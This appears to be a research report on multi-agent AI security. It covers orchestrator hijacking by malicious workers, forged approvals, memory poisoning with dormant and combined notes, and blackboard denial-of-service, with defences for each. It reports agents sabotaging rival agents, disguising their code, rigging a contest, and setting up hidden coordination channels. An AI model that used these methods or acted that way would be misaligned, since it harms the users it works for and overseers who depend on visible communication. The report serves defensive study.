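Making the orchestrator more capable doesn't necessarily help either. In one of Triedman and colleagues' comparisons, a stronger model in that role made attacks more successful, probably because the attacker needs the team to complete several steps in the right order. A capable orchestrator is better at this whether the steps serve the user or the attacker. Naik and colleagues excluded two smaller models from their main tests because these couldn't answer simple questions, let alone carry out an attack. However, Claude Sonnet 4 was capable enough for the tests and resisted all the attacks, so greater capability doesn't always mean greater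 risk.

### Tests with 2026 models

In *The Show-Up Attack*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested six current models as orchestrators, each in charge of nine workers with separate jobs, such as messaging and payments. Unlike in Triedman and colleagues' experiment, the worker itself was malicious. It tried to persuade the orchestrator to involve it in tasks outside its job, where it might see private information or direct other workers. Both attacks depend on the orchestrator believing what a worker reports.

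The figures below are for attacks in which the malicious worker ran on Qwen3.8-Flash, had one opportunity and relied only on its own messages.

| Orchestrator | Tasks outside its job that the worker got into | Fall in the team's task success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 73% | 11 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 63% | 2 points |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 58% | 3 points |
| Kimi-K3 | 56% | 4 points |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 39% | 4 points |
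| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 32% | 2 points |

GPT-5.6-Sol was the easiest to persuade, and in the worst case the malicious worker got into 93% of the tasks. More reasoning didn't reliably help, and Qwen3.8-Flash became steadily more vulnerable to one kind of deception as its reasoning effort increased. False evidence made a large difference for some models. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash played every role, the worker got into 1% of tasks with an unsupported claim and 53% when it added fabricated records.

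With five of the six orchestrators, the team's success at its real tasks fell by four points or less, so an owner who looked only at finished work would probably notice nothing. The logs may be more useful, because a successful attack added about 4.4 tool calls per task and a failed one about 0.6. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests in a simulation with fixed roles, so the rates don't show how often such attacks succeed against deployed systems.

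### Doubting what workers report

The simplest defence is to tell the orchestrator to treat workers' reports as untrusted input. Triedman and colleagues tested no defences, but Zhang and colleagues tested this one by warning the orchestrator in its instructions not to accept other agents' claims of authority. The warning cut GPT-5.6-Sol's rate from 83% to 26% against bare claims. It did little against one of the other deceptions and made another more successful against GPT-5.6-Sol.

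They also tried making every assignment pass through the orchestrator, so that workers could no longer delegate to one another. This reduced the success rate of one kind of attack on GPT-5.6-Sol from 85% to 52%. Another kind still succeeded more than 85% of the time, even though the malicious worker could now only advise the orchestrator.

Suspicious agents can also block legitimate work. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a researcher gathered material, a reviewer approved or rejected each task and an executor changed a database. The researcher and reviewer ran on the same 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. The team went through a set of 36 legitimate and 24 unsafe tasks three times.

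In one test, the researcher agent retrieved a document containing a forged approval. The reviewer agent never approved an unsafe task because of it, but treated the forgery as so suspicious that it also rejected 59.3% of the legitimate tasks in one set of runs and 49.1% in another. An attacker can therefore block about half of such a team's legitimate work without taking over the team.

Safin and colleagues then put a filter in front of the reviewer to remove any claim that somebody had already approved the task. It removed the forged approval in 97.2% of the attacked runs and removed nothing from clean documents. With the filter, the reviewer rejected 7.4% of legitimate tasks, down from 49.1%. It also approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), having approved none before, but a separate authorisation check stopped all three. Safin and colleagues think the obvious forgery had been making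 the reviewer reject tasks of every kind.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

A warning still leaves the orchestrator to decide which parts of a report are facts and which are instructions. A stronger defence, which Reid and colleagues call plan-as-code, takes that decision away from it. A planning agent writes a short program instead of handling the data itself. For the café chain, the program might fetch the supplier's price and place an order if it has fallen since last month. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and blocks any attempt to send it somewhere unauthorised.

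If the planning agent writes the program before anyone reads the supplier's page, text on the page can't add a step, but it can still supply a false price, so the company needs another way to check the price. Reid and colleagues also describe reference indirection, in which agents work with placeholders such as "supplier's price" and never see the value. Trusted software fills in the value at the end, after checking that the agent has permission to output it. Reid and colleagues recommend both designs mainly to prevent leaks of private data, but the same separation makes it harder for planted text to redirect a team.

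A fixed program is less flexible than an agent. If the supplier has moved its price list, the program fails, whereas an agent would have followed the link to the new page. Tasks that depend on reading something and deciding what to do next, such as investigating a complaint, are hard to plan in advance.

Structured handoffs are a cheaper partial measure. Workers report in a form with fixed fields, such as price, quantity and delivery date, and software rejects anything that doesn't fit. Reid and colleagues rank this among the most worthwhile technical investments for a company that runs its own agents. Structured handoffs also reduce honest misunderstandings. In their example, a booking agent has to ask for the departure airport if the form doesn't include one, but would have guessed if given a free-text request. Asking takes time, and a form can carry only what its designer anticipated.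 A free-text comment box would remove that limit but could let hostile text through again.

### Giving each task only the permissions it needs

Least privilege limits what a deceived agent can do. The café chain's web reader doesn't need to run programs, and the agent that pays suppliers only needs to pay those on an approved list. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at every delegation, so that a worker receives a small part of the orchestrator's authority and can't pass on more than it has.

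*OMNI-LEAK* shows that dividing permissions among workers is not enough. One worker could access the private data and the other could send email, and the orchestrator combined these abilities. Permissions therefore have to depend on the task as well as the worker. If the task is to compare coffee prices, no agent working on it should be able to make a payment, even if one of them pays suppliers as part of other tasks.

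Red Hat describes a way to do this with access tokens, which are digital passes that software presents with its requests. When an orchestrator calls a worker or a tool, it exchanges the user's token for a new one that names both the user and the agent acting for the user. The new token works only for that worker or tool, allows fewer actions and soon expires. In the staff database, a question about a colleague's department could then come with permission to read only the public table, even if the employee asking was entitled to see more.

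*Secure multi-agent orchestration*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, applies the same principle to groups of agents. It recommends sorting agents into trust zones by role and risk, and allowing messages between zones only along documented routes. The café chain could put every agent that reads outside material in one zone and every agent that can spend money in another. AWS warns against the common mistake of running a whole team as a single zone, because a problem with one agent can then spread to all the others before anyone understands its extent. Another common mistake it lists is letting any user or program in the account start, stop or modify any workflow.

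Somebody has to decide in advance what each task requires, which is difficult when the agent is general-purpose. Reid and colleagues report that companies often get a system through risk assessment by restricting its actions until an assessor can list them all. This makes the system safer but rules out many of the jobs a company might want an agent to do.

### Confirming actions outside the team

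In their most severe test, Safin and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had already failed and replaced it with a program that forged an approval for every task. The executor carried out every unsafe task when there was no further check, but none when an authorisation check was added at the executor.

The authorisation check combined a signed approval, valid for a single task, with a separate policy stating which actions were allowed. When the attacker also had the signing key, the policy alone stopped every unsafe action and the signature alone stopped none.

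That comparison ran each task only once, and the policy was based on the same labels the researchers used to score the results. They repeated the main test with a handwritten list of permitted actions and again saw no unsafe action. But the list agreed with the correct answer on all 60 tasks, and a company with more varied work is unlikely to write one that accurate. Any gap in the company's list will either let a harmful action through or block a legitimate one.

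Reid and colleagues argue that checking authority at the time of each action is especially important after a handoff, a delay or a retry. A worker should never take the orchestrator's instruction as proof that the action is authorised. Red Hat adds that the orchestrator may enforce the rules but shouldn't set them. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can't raise the payment limit if it is in a separate system that the orchestrator can't change.

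The company can also require a person's approval for actions that nobody can undo, such as a large payment to a new supplier. The possible loss L is high enough to justify the reviewer's time even when the team is usually right. The reviewer should see the original invoice or web page, because someone who reads only the orchestrator's summary is in the same position as the worker that receives its instructions.

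People can review only a limited number of actions. If the café chain asked one employee to approve 200 actions a day and each took two minutes, the reviews would take six hours and 40 minutes. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. They suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds that load, the system should slow down or pause its less important agents. The company can test its reviewers by slipping in requests they should reject and counting how many they catch.

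Some attacks will get past all this, so a company also needs to notice them and stop the agents involved. AWS recommends watching for unusual communication between agents, such as a sudden rise in messages, or contact between two agents that don't normally communicate. It also recommends circuit breakers, which cut off a failing agent before the failure spreads through the workflow.

Stopping the orchestrator may not stop the workers it started. Reid and colleagues advise building the system so that shutting down an orchestrator also shuts down every agent below it. They also recommend that agents stop by themselves after a time limit, which would work even if a compromised orchestrator failed to pass on the shutdown signal.

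## Blackboards designed for agent teams

In the attacks on orchestrators, one agent relayed hostile text to the rest of the team. On a blackboard, agents read one another's posts directly. The design comes from Hearsay-II, a 1970s program that answered spoken questions about computer science abstracts. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) reports that the program had a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90% of test sentences correctly.

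### How Hearsay-II chose between guesses

Speech is ambiguous at every level. If a listener is unsure whether a speaker said "tell" or "till", and whether a later word was "rings" or "brings", there are already four possible phrases. Hearsay-II divided the problem among independent programs called knowledge sources. One cut the sound into short segments, another guessed syllables from the segments, and a third guessed words from the syllables. Others joined words into phrases or predicted words that the earlier programs had missed. They communicated only through the blackboard, where any program could post a hypothesis or change an existing one.

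Each hypothesis identified a stretch of sound and gave a possible interpretation of it. It also had links to supporting hypotheses and a credibility rating from 0 to 100, which a separate program calculated. Incompatible hypotheses, such as "tell" and "till", could stay on the board together until the evidence favoured one of them.

In one cycle, the word-guessing program might read the syllables on the board and post both "tell" and "till". The rating program immediately rates each word. A monitor detects the new entries and queues every program that can use them, including the one that joins words into sequences. The scheduler estimates how much running each queued program would help with understanding the whole sentence, and runs the most promising one. If that program produces a phrase that contains "tell" and fits the recording well, "tell" becomes more credible and "till" less so.

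The scheduler was necessary because the programs always had far more possible actions than the computer had time for. The word-guessing program alone typically proposed about 50 words for each syllable position. The scheduler favoured work on credible hypotheses, but the system could also downgrade a leading hypothesis if no program built on it soon. The cycle stopped when a complete sentence had a high enough rating or the allotted computing resources ran out.

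### What a shared board saves

A knowledge source had to recognize the kinds of entry it could use, but it did not have to identify the program that had written them. The same is true of agents on a blackboard. The café chain could add an agent that looks up delivery charges without telling the price agent about it, and could later remove the new agent without changing the others.

A blackboard also needs fewer connections. If every agent in a team of n talks directly to every other, the team needs n(n − 1)/2 connections, which is 990 for 45 agents. With a blackboard, the same team needs only 45, one from each agent to the board.

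The agents don't necessarily read any less, however. If each of the 45 agents posts one message and everyone reads everything, the team reads 45 × 44 = 1,980 messages, the same number as if each agent had written to all the others. Every agent is also exposed to whatever any other agent posts. Designers can reduce both problems by limiting which messages each agent reads.

### Measured gains

In *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025) tested a blackboard on questions whose answers lay in a large collection of data files. A main agent posted a request describing the data it needed. Each helper agent had already studied one group of related files, and it decided for itself whether it could help with the request. Another helper searched the web. In one example, three of eight helpers responded, and together their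 answers covered every file the main agent needed.

The most informative baseline used the same main agent and helpers, but the main agent had to choose helpers by name and assign them tasks, as an orchestrator does. In another baseline, software retrieved the five files that best matched the question. The scores below are averages over three benchmarks.

| Model | File retrieval | Orchestrator | Blackboard | Gain over the better baseline |
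|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 3.9% | 5.0% | 7.9% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 14.5% | 16.5% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.5% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 19% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 23.0% | 27.6% | 31.4% | 14% |

The 57% relative gain amounts to less than three percentage points because Qwen3-Coder rarely succeeded with any method. The blackboard helped most where there were many files to search. On the astronomy questions, which had 1,556 files, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.5% with an orchestrator and 18.0% with a blackboard. This fits Salemi and colleagues' explanation that an orchestrator can't assign work well when it doesn't know what each helper has.

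The blackboard took about as long as the orchestrator but cost about 1.8 times as much per question. Its score was about 1.19 times as high, so each point cost roughly 1.5 times as much. The experiment didn't hold token use equal, so some of the gain may have come from having more agents work on each request.

Helpers in this system write their answers to a separate response board that only the main agent can read. Salemi and colleagues chose this design so that helpers would not influence each other. A false answer can therefore mislead the main agent but not the other helpers. The design also means that the experiment measured the benefit of letting helpers volunteer, but not of letting them build on each other's findings as Hearsay-II's programs did.

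Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, using a shared forum to read and review one another's reports. A separate agent made the final decision on each report. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each assigned a location to search, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

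The separate agents had been told to search the core code, but about half of the 266 flaws the team found were outside it. Within the core code, the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw found. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the forum's main advantage may have been that agents could choose where to search and specialise in particular kinds of flaw.

### Terrarium, a testbed for attacks

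The agents in both of those teams were trying to help. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) is a blackboard system for studying what happens when some agents or messages are hostile. Its agents solve joint problems, and each has private information, so none could work out the answer alone.

The testbed has three such problems. In the first, ten agents schedule meetings by choosing among ten one-hour slots, and each knows only its own user's preferences and priorities. In the second, eight agents decide when to run household appliances so that total demand stays within the sustainable power supply. In the third, six agents choose outfits for their users, who have favourite colours and may want to match one person or avoid matching another. A simulated environment scores the agents' combined choices, which makes any damage from an attack measurable.

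Terrarium uses several boards instead of one. Agents share a board when their choices affect one another, which keeps irrelevant conversations out of their limited input. They can read a board and add to it but can't erase anything. Each run has a planning phase, in which agents discuss their plans, and an action phase, in which they commit to their choices. According to UMass AISec's *Terrarium Framework Documentation*, the tools for reading and posting are available during planning, and the software saves a copy of every board after each agent's turn. Researchers can use these copies to trace an attack.

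In ordinary runs, GPT-4.1 scored 83.1 on meetings, 66.2 on appliances and 58.0 on outfits, where 0 is the worst possible result and 100 the best. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini scored 81.8, 65.4 and 61.0. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored highest on appliances, at 77.4, but it often failed to make all its choices, and its score excludes those incomplete runs. The models are old, so these scores are weak evidence of what current agents could achieve.

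Nakamura and colleagues then attacked the meeting-scheduling team, using GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attack | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One misaligned agent | Meeting score (81.8 without an attack) | 81.7 |
| False messages, injected once | Meeting score | 80.8 |
| False messages, injected twice | Meeting score | 80.6 |
| False messages, injected three times | Meeting score | 79.1 |
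| Data theft | Accuracy of the private details obtained | 100% |
| Denial of service | Share of 30 runs that ended in an error | 100% |

The attacks on the team's decisions had little effect. Nakamura and colleagues write that one adversarial agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but the score fell by only 0.1 points, and they acknowledge that none of the drops was significant. More injections lowered the score further, though even the 2.7-point drop was smaller than the normal variation between runs. The score could also miss a successful attack, because it covers everyone's meetings and an attacker could move one particular meeting with little effect on the total.

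In the data theft test, one agent had learned private information from another, and an attacker's agent asked the first agent for it. The first agent had explicit instructions not to reveal anything private about other agents, but it shared the information anyway. Withholding the information from that agent would have been safer than relying on those instructions.

The denial-of-service attack exploits the blackboard more effectively. The attacker adds long blocks of filler to its posts, and agents that read the board load the filler with everything else until they exceed their model's input limit. If nobody can erase posts, the filler stays. The attack cost a fraction of what the team spent on its real task, and it became cheaper relative to the task as more agents took part. Limiting post length would stop the simplest version, but an attacker could still send many short posts.

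### Conflicting goals in one codebase

The agents in Terrarium shared a goal. Anthropic tested what happens in a shared codebase when the agents' goals are incompatible, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each copy had its own virtual machine, the program ran on a fourth, and no copy knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

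Each agent soon found that something was undoing its work. With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down the others' programs. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent, which was rewriting the program in Rust, planned to make its version identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

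How the conflict ended depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking the others out or never reached a settlement. In other runs, all but one of the agents gave up. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In some of those runs, an agent first won by force and later reversed what it had done, so the figure overstates how peaceful Mythos 5 was.

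To make peace, agents often left apologies and explanations in the shared code, in text files or in the notes attached to their changes. They removed their hostile programs and asked for a human to decide. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best. The Rust agent looked for criteria that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. When Rust won, the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them.

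The experiment doesn't show how often such conflicts would happen in practice, because the researchers gave the agents goals that could not all be met. But a company could create the same situation by accident, for example if two departments gave their agents contradictory instructions. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) argues that increasingly small mistakes could start conflicts like this if training makes agents more eager to complete their tasks. All three agents had enough control over the fourth machine to lock the others out. With narrower permissions, they could still have overwritten each other's work, but they could not have disabled each other's accounts.

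Agents that share a codebase may not cooperate, even when their goals are compatible. Anthropic also asked teams of up to 80 agents to build a computer game, and all the games were bad. Teams running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but many conflicted and few were accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files.

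### Blackboards that nobody planned

A team can build a blackboard without meaning to. *An Accidental Blackboard* (Edwards-Alexander, 2026) describes how this happened at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Ten engineers spent four days using agents to build a system that helps airlines recover from disruptions such as a broken aircraft or a sick crew member. All the agents worked in one code repository and stored their plans there. To catch conflicting changes early, the engineers told the agents to continually save their work to the repository and fetch everyone else's.

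This meant that every agent also received the others' updated plans. One agent was writing a component that searches for ways to recover from a disruption, which depended on another agent's component for checking whether a proposed recovery is valid. When one agent marked a line of its plan as in progress, the other left that line alone. When the work was finished, the other agent could see that it was free to continue and could read notes on how the finished part worked.

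The engineers noticed this and began to use it. They told one agent to watch the repository for a cost model that somebody else was building and to connect it when it arrived, which the agent did. However, the constant updates overloaded the software that automatically tests each change, so the team went back to sharing work in larger batches, and the agents no longer received frequent updates. Edwards-Alexander doubts that he could reliably reproduce the behaviour, and has started building a separate blackboard for coding agents. His account shows how a blackboard can appear, but it covers one project and has no comparison with a team that lacked the shared plans, so it can't establish how much the blackboard helped.

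An accidental blackboard is easy to overlook in a security review. Engineers who think of a repository as a place for code may not check who can write to the plans or whether a line marked "done" is true. Agents can also create such channels when their developers don't want them. Anderson cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. OpenAI's agents set up a hidden message board during a test in July 2026. Anderson also warns, more speculatively, that one misleading feature of a shared repository could make many agents misbehave at once.

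### What newer systems leave out

Hearsay-II had methods for judging entries, tracing their support and deciding what to do next. The newer systems keep the shared board but only some of these methods.

| System | Rating of entries | Support for an entry | How the next action is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | 0 to 100, from a separate program | Links to other hypotheses | Scheduler runs the most promising action |
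| Data-discovery blackboard | None, but the main agent judges each answer | File locations, code and samples of the data | Helpers volunteer and the main agent decides what to do with their answers |
| Terrarium | None | Whatever the agent writes in its post | Fixed planning and action phases |
| Thoughtworks repository | None | Plans, code and notes | Engineers give tasks and agents follow the plans |

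The lack of a scheduler matters most when agents compete for something limited. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that submitted requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests. A scheduler would prevent this, but it would restore some of the central control that blackboards are meant to avoid. Anyone who controlled it could push a false entry to the front of the queue.

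Ratings would let the café chain's agents treat a doubtful price differently from a well-supported one. A $12 price from a blurred table might get a rating of 40, and a $21 price from the supplier's current list might get 90. A purchasing agent could then ignore the $12 price or ask for better evidence. Without ratings, each agent that reads the board has to judge both prices again.

Hearsay-II's rating method would need changes for agent teams. It gave more credibility to hypotheses that supported each other, which worked because it could also compare them with the recording. Agents often have no equivalent of the recording, and agreement alone can mislead them. Anthropic tested groups of four agents on a choice between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. Groups using Mythos 5 chose correctly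 about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. If a blackboard raised an entry's rating whenever another agent repeated it, the rating could rise without any new evidence.

Hearsay-II's links showed which hypotheses supported an entry, but they were not designed to prove who had written it. The researchers controlled every program that could write to the board, so the rating program could rely on the information that other programs attached to their hypotheses. On a modern blackboard, a hostile agent could attach false evidence to its own post or post under another agent's name. Terrarium's design allows for optional authentication tags on messages. Code repositories usually record an author for each change, but unless the author signs the change, that name is only what the author's software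 supplied.

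## Poisoned memory and the spread of a false entry

Many agents keep a long-term memory, a store of notes that persists across sessions, because a model's limited input may not hold everything an agent learns during a long job. Memory poisoning means getting a false or hostile note into that store. A poisoned note can affect every later task that retrieves it, whereas an ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the agent's input. The agent also treats the note as information it had already learned. Three benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often memory poisoning succeeds.

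### One entry from writing to rewriting

Suppose an attacker adds a line to a coffee supplier's online price page saying that deposits now go to a new bank account. The café chain's purchasing agent visits the page only to compare prices. When the session ends, the memory software has a model summarise it, and the summary includes the new account.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four routes by which outside text gets into an agent's memory. The agent may obey text that tells it to remember something, or it may follow a standing instruction to save anything useful. The software may condense a session that has grown too long, or turn a finished task into a reusable procedure. Only the first route requires the attacker to write something that looks like a command.

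Storage can make the note more convincing. The software may merge it with other notes or reduce it to a single fact, so that "the supplier's page gives a new account" becomes "deposits go to the new account". Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which stored notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. (Most of the survey's authors work for a company that makes memory software.)

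Two weeks later, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier's deposit. The software finds stored notes that resemble the request and adds them to the agent's input, and the agent pays the attacker. The agent then saves a record saying that it paid the deposit to the new account as usual, which creates a second bad note that looks like evidence for the first.

The effect can be stronger in agents that write their own procedures. Dash and colleagues describe an agent system called HERMES that revises a procedure after each use and treats every step that ran without an error as sound. Later steps may depend on a hostile step, which makes it harder to remove. Lin and colleagues add that the poisoning ends before the harm begins, so a monitor that checks one session at a time can't detect both.

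### How often a poisoned note takes effect

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 attacks. They ran it on HERMES and another agent system, OpenClaw, using the model GPT-OSS-120B for both. Each test has two sessions. In the first, the agent does an ordinary task that involves a document, email or tool result containing hostile text. A separate model then checks the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction. In the second, a user makes a related request, and the researchers check whether the agent's response reflects the instruction.

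OpenClaw saved the attacker's instruction in 34% of cases and HERMES in 67%. Once saved, the instruction affected the later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

Both systems ran on the same model, so the difference comes from the software around it. HERMES saves more freely and loads its stored notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent decides to search it. In tests involving email, Slack and web pages, the hostile text reached the agent in a block labelled as untrusted, which may have made both systems more resistant to it than they would be in normal use.

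*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) varied the model instead, testing ten, from the small Qwen3-8B to GPT-5, on 1,227 hand-checked cases. Each model worked with three kinds of memory, which stored whole passages, separate facts or layered summaries. With no defence, 62.6% of the attacks produced the answer the attacker wanted. More capable models were not safer, with the rate lowest for GPT-4o, at 54.7%, and highest for GPT-5, at 66.9%.

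Memories that stored whole passages were the most vulnerable, because they kept the attacker's words intact. Hostile text also did more damage when it came from a tool or another agent than from the user, which is a concern for any team of agents.

Neither benchmark follows a poisoned note for long. For *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks each, covering office work, travel, banking and Slack. They planted hostile text once, usually in the first task, and then let the agent continue. They compared five memory systems, mainly using GPT-5.6-Luna, and had a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, tune the planted text to each system. The table covers sequences that stay within one kind of work. The figure before each arrow is for the original text, and the figure after it is for the tuned text.

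| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Retrievals that led to the attacker's action | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% → 93% | 23% → 47% | 21% → 44% |
| Graphiti | 33% → 31% | 23% → 30% | 8% → 9% |
| Letta | 65% → 72% | 24% → 64% | 15% → 46% |
| Mem0 | 57% → 72% | 14% → 29% | 8% → 21% |
| Memora | 86% → 93% | 24% → 32% | 20% → 30% |

A false entry that has been stored is not always retrieved. Graphiti stored the original text in 98% of runs but returned it in only a third of later tasks, because its search returns short facts and not the sessions they came from. Tuning helped the attacker mostly by making agents more likely to act on what they retrieved. In repeat tests with three other models, the order of the memory systems changed, but Graphiti always had the smallest share of affected tasks.

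A memory that already holds a lot is harder to poison. In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The poison then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. But with Memora, it still caused at least one harmful action in 45% of the sequences.

All three benchmarks test a single agent's memory. Dash and colleagues excluded memory stores that several users share. Gao and colleagues planted some notes through messages from other agents, but each note went into one agent's memory. The results therefore show how an agent's own notes mislead it, and applying them to a team that shares a store is an extrapolation.

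Lin and colleagues summarise the closest evidence on teams of agents, which comes from work in which Das and colleagues gave agents harmful goals. The agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one that ran on a different model. When the researchers turned off the memory system, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

### Notes that look harmless one at a time

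The most obvious defence is to check each note before storing it. Gao and colleagues sorted their attacks into three levels to test the limits of this defence. Some notes are visibly harmful, such as one that says a company's software now runs at an address the attacker controls.

Other poisoned entries are harmful only in combination. One note records that the company has two places to run its software, another that the newer one is faster, and a third gives the newer one's address, which the attacker controls. Each is the sort of information an agent should remember, but an agent that retrieves all three will send the company's software to the attacker.

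A dormant note does nothing until a particular task triggers it. For example, a note might contain an instruction to send a hidden copy of the end-of-month financial report to an outside address. The note does not affect any other task, so a test of the agent's behaviour just after it saved the note would show nothing wrong.

A check that reads one note at a time can't see a combination, because the combination does not exist until the agent retrieves the notes together. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by removing notes from the agent's input and measuring how much its answer changed. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the changes from removing each of two notes alone, and Δ₁₂ the change from removing both. Their measure of interaction is

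Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂.

If each note does its own harm, the separate effects add up to the joint effect and Ω is zero. If the harm requires both notes, removing either one removes all of it, so Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₁₂ are equal and Ω is positive. Ω averaged 0.176 for the combination attacks. A dormant note's influence was 0.242 higher with its trigger than without it.

The next table shows how often the attacks still succeeded under several defences, averaged over the ten models.

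| Defence | Harmful on its face | Harmful in combination | Dormant | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Favouring reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Consistency check before storing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Language model judging each note before storing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Several defences together | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

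The consistency check, which examines notes one by one, stopped about 90% of the obviously harmful attacks, but only 56% of the combinations and 64% of the dormant notes. Some dormant notes look suspicious on their own, like the one about copying financial reports to an outsider.

Favouring reliable sources did little overall but worked well against attacks that combine notes, because an attack that needs three notes fails if the search leaves one out. None of the defences in the table reduced accuracy on clean tasks by more than about a percentage point.

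Filters designed for prompt injection have a similar weakness. Dash and colleagues tested four of them. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of poisoning attempts while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text. It caught 84% of attempts that contained commands or other telltale patterns, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary information, such as a network guide that lists a password-stealing site as the place to log in again. Adapting PromptArmor to memory poisoning did not help.

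### How one entry becomes many

A simple model shows how far one bad note could spread through a shared store:

new bad entries = tasks × chance of retrieval × chance of adoption × entries rewritten

Suppose a team performs 1,000 tasks using the store. A task has a 10% chance of retrieving the note about the supplier's new account, an agent that retrieves it has a 50% chance of adopting it, and each agent that adopts it writes one new note repeating it. The expected number of new bad entries is

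1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 50.

The formula does not include the number of agents, since twenty agents doing 50 tasks each count the same as one agent doing 1,000. Sharing memory matters because one bad note can then affect all 1,000 tasks. If each of the twenty agents had its own memory, a bad note in one memory would produce 2.5 copies on average, and the other nineteen agents would never see it.

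The 50 are copies made directly from the original. How many more notes the copies of those copies add depends on which tasks retrieve them. If only a tenth of tasks concern payments to this supplier, and all of those already retrieve the original, the copies will be retrieved in the same tasks and the total will stay at 50. If each copy instead has an independent 10% chance of being retrieved in any task, the store will soon hold so many that almost every task retrieves at least one. Half of all tasks will then add another bad note, and the total will pass 400 within the same 1,000 tasks.

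A narrow payment instruction would probably behave more like the lower case, because in the mixed sequences that Yang and colleagues ran, the poison mostly affected the kind of work it targeted.

Their results also give a rough check on the assumed probabilities. A 10% chance of retrieval and a 50% chance of adoption mean that the note affects 5% of tasks, close to the highest rate they measured in a well-filled memory (5.3%). The rate was 8% to 46% in the emptier memories, but applying those higher rates to 1,000 tasks would probably overstate the spread, because their sequences had at most 60 tasks and retrieval usually became less likely over time.

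The number of entries rewritten is the least certain part of the model because none of the benchmarks measures how many copies each use produces. Yang and colleagues left retrieved notes out of the record that the agent saved after each task, so the poison could be copied only through what the agent said and did. A system that saves the agent's entire input would make more copies, because it would save the bad note even when the agent read it and ignored it.

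Deleting the original note leaves the 50 copies in place. If they come up in the same tenth of tasks as the original did, the next task is as likely to retrieve a bad note as it was before the deletion. The copies also may not resemble the original, so a search for the attacker's sentence wouldn't find a note saying that the agent paid the deposit as usual.

Copies were common. When Yang and colleagues used the tuned text, between 37% and 63% of poisoned retrievals, depending on the memory system, included an entry that the agent or its memory software had created or rewritten after the attack. Deleting only the original entries would have left those retrievals poisoned.

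Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues that tested deletion directly. An agent learned new skills from records of its earlier work, and some early skills were harmful. Removing these harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### Spread by direct message

When agents communicate by direct message, a false idea reaches only the agents that its sender contacts, and it goes no further unless they pass it on. If each affected agent messages c others, and each of those adopts the idea with probability b, one affected agent produces

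R = c × b

more on average. With four contacts and a 20% chance of adoption, R is 0.8. The spread then dies out after reaching 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents on average, including the first. If the chance of adoption rises to 30%, R is 1.2, and the idea can keep spreading until it runs out of new agents to reach.

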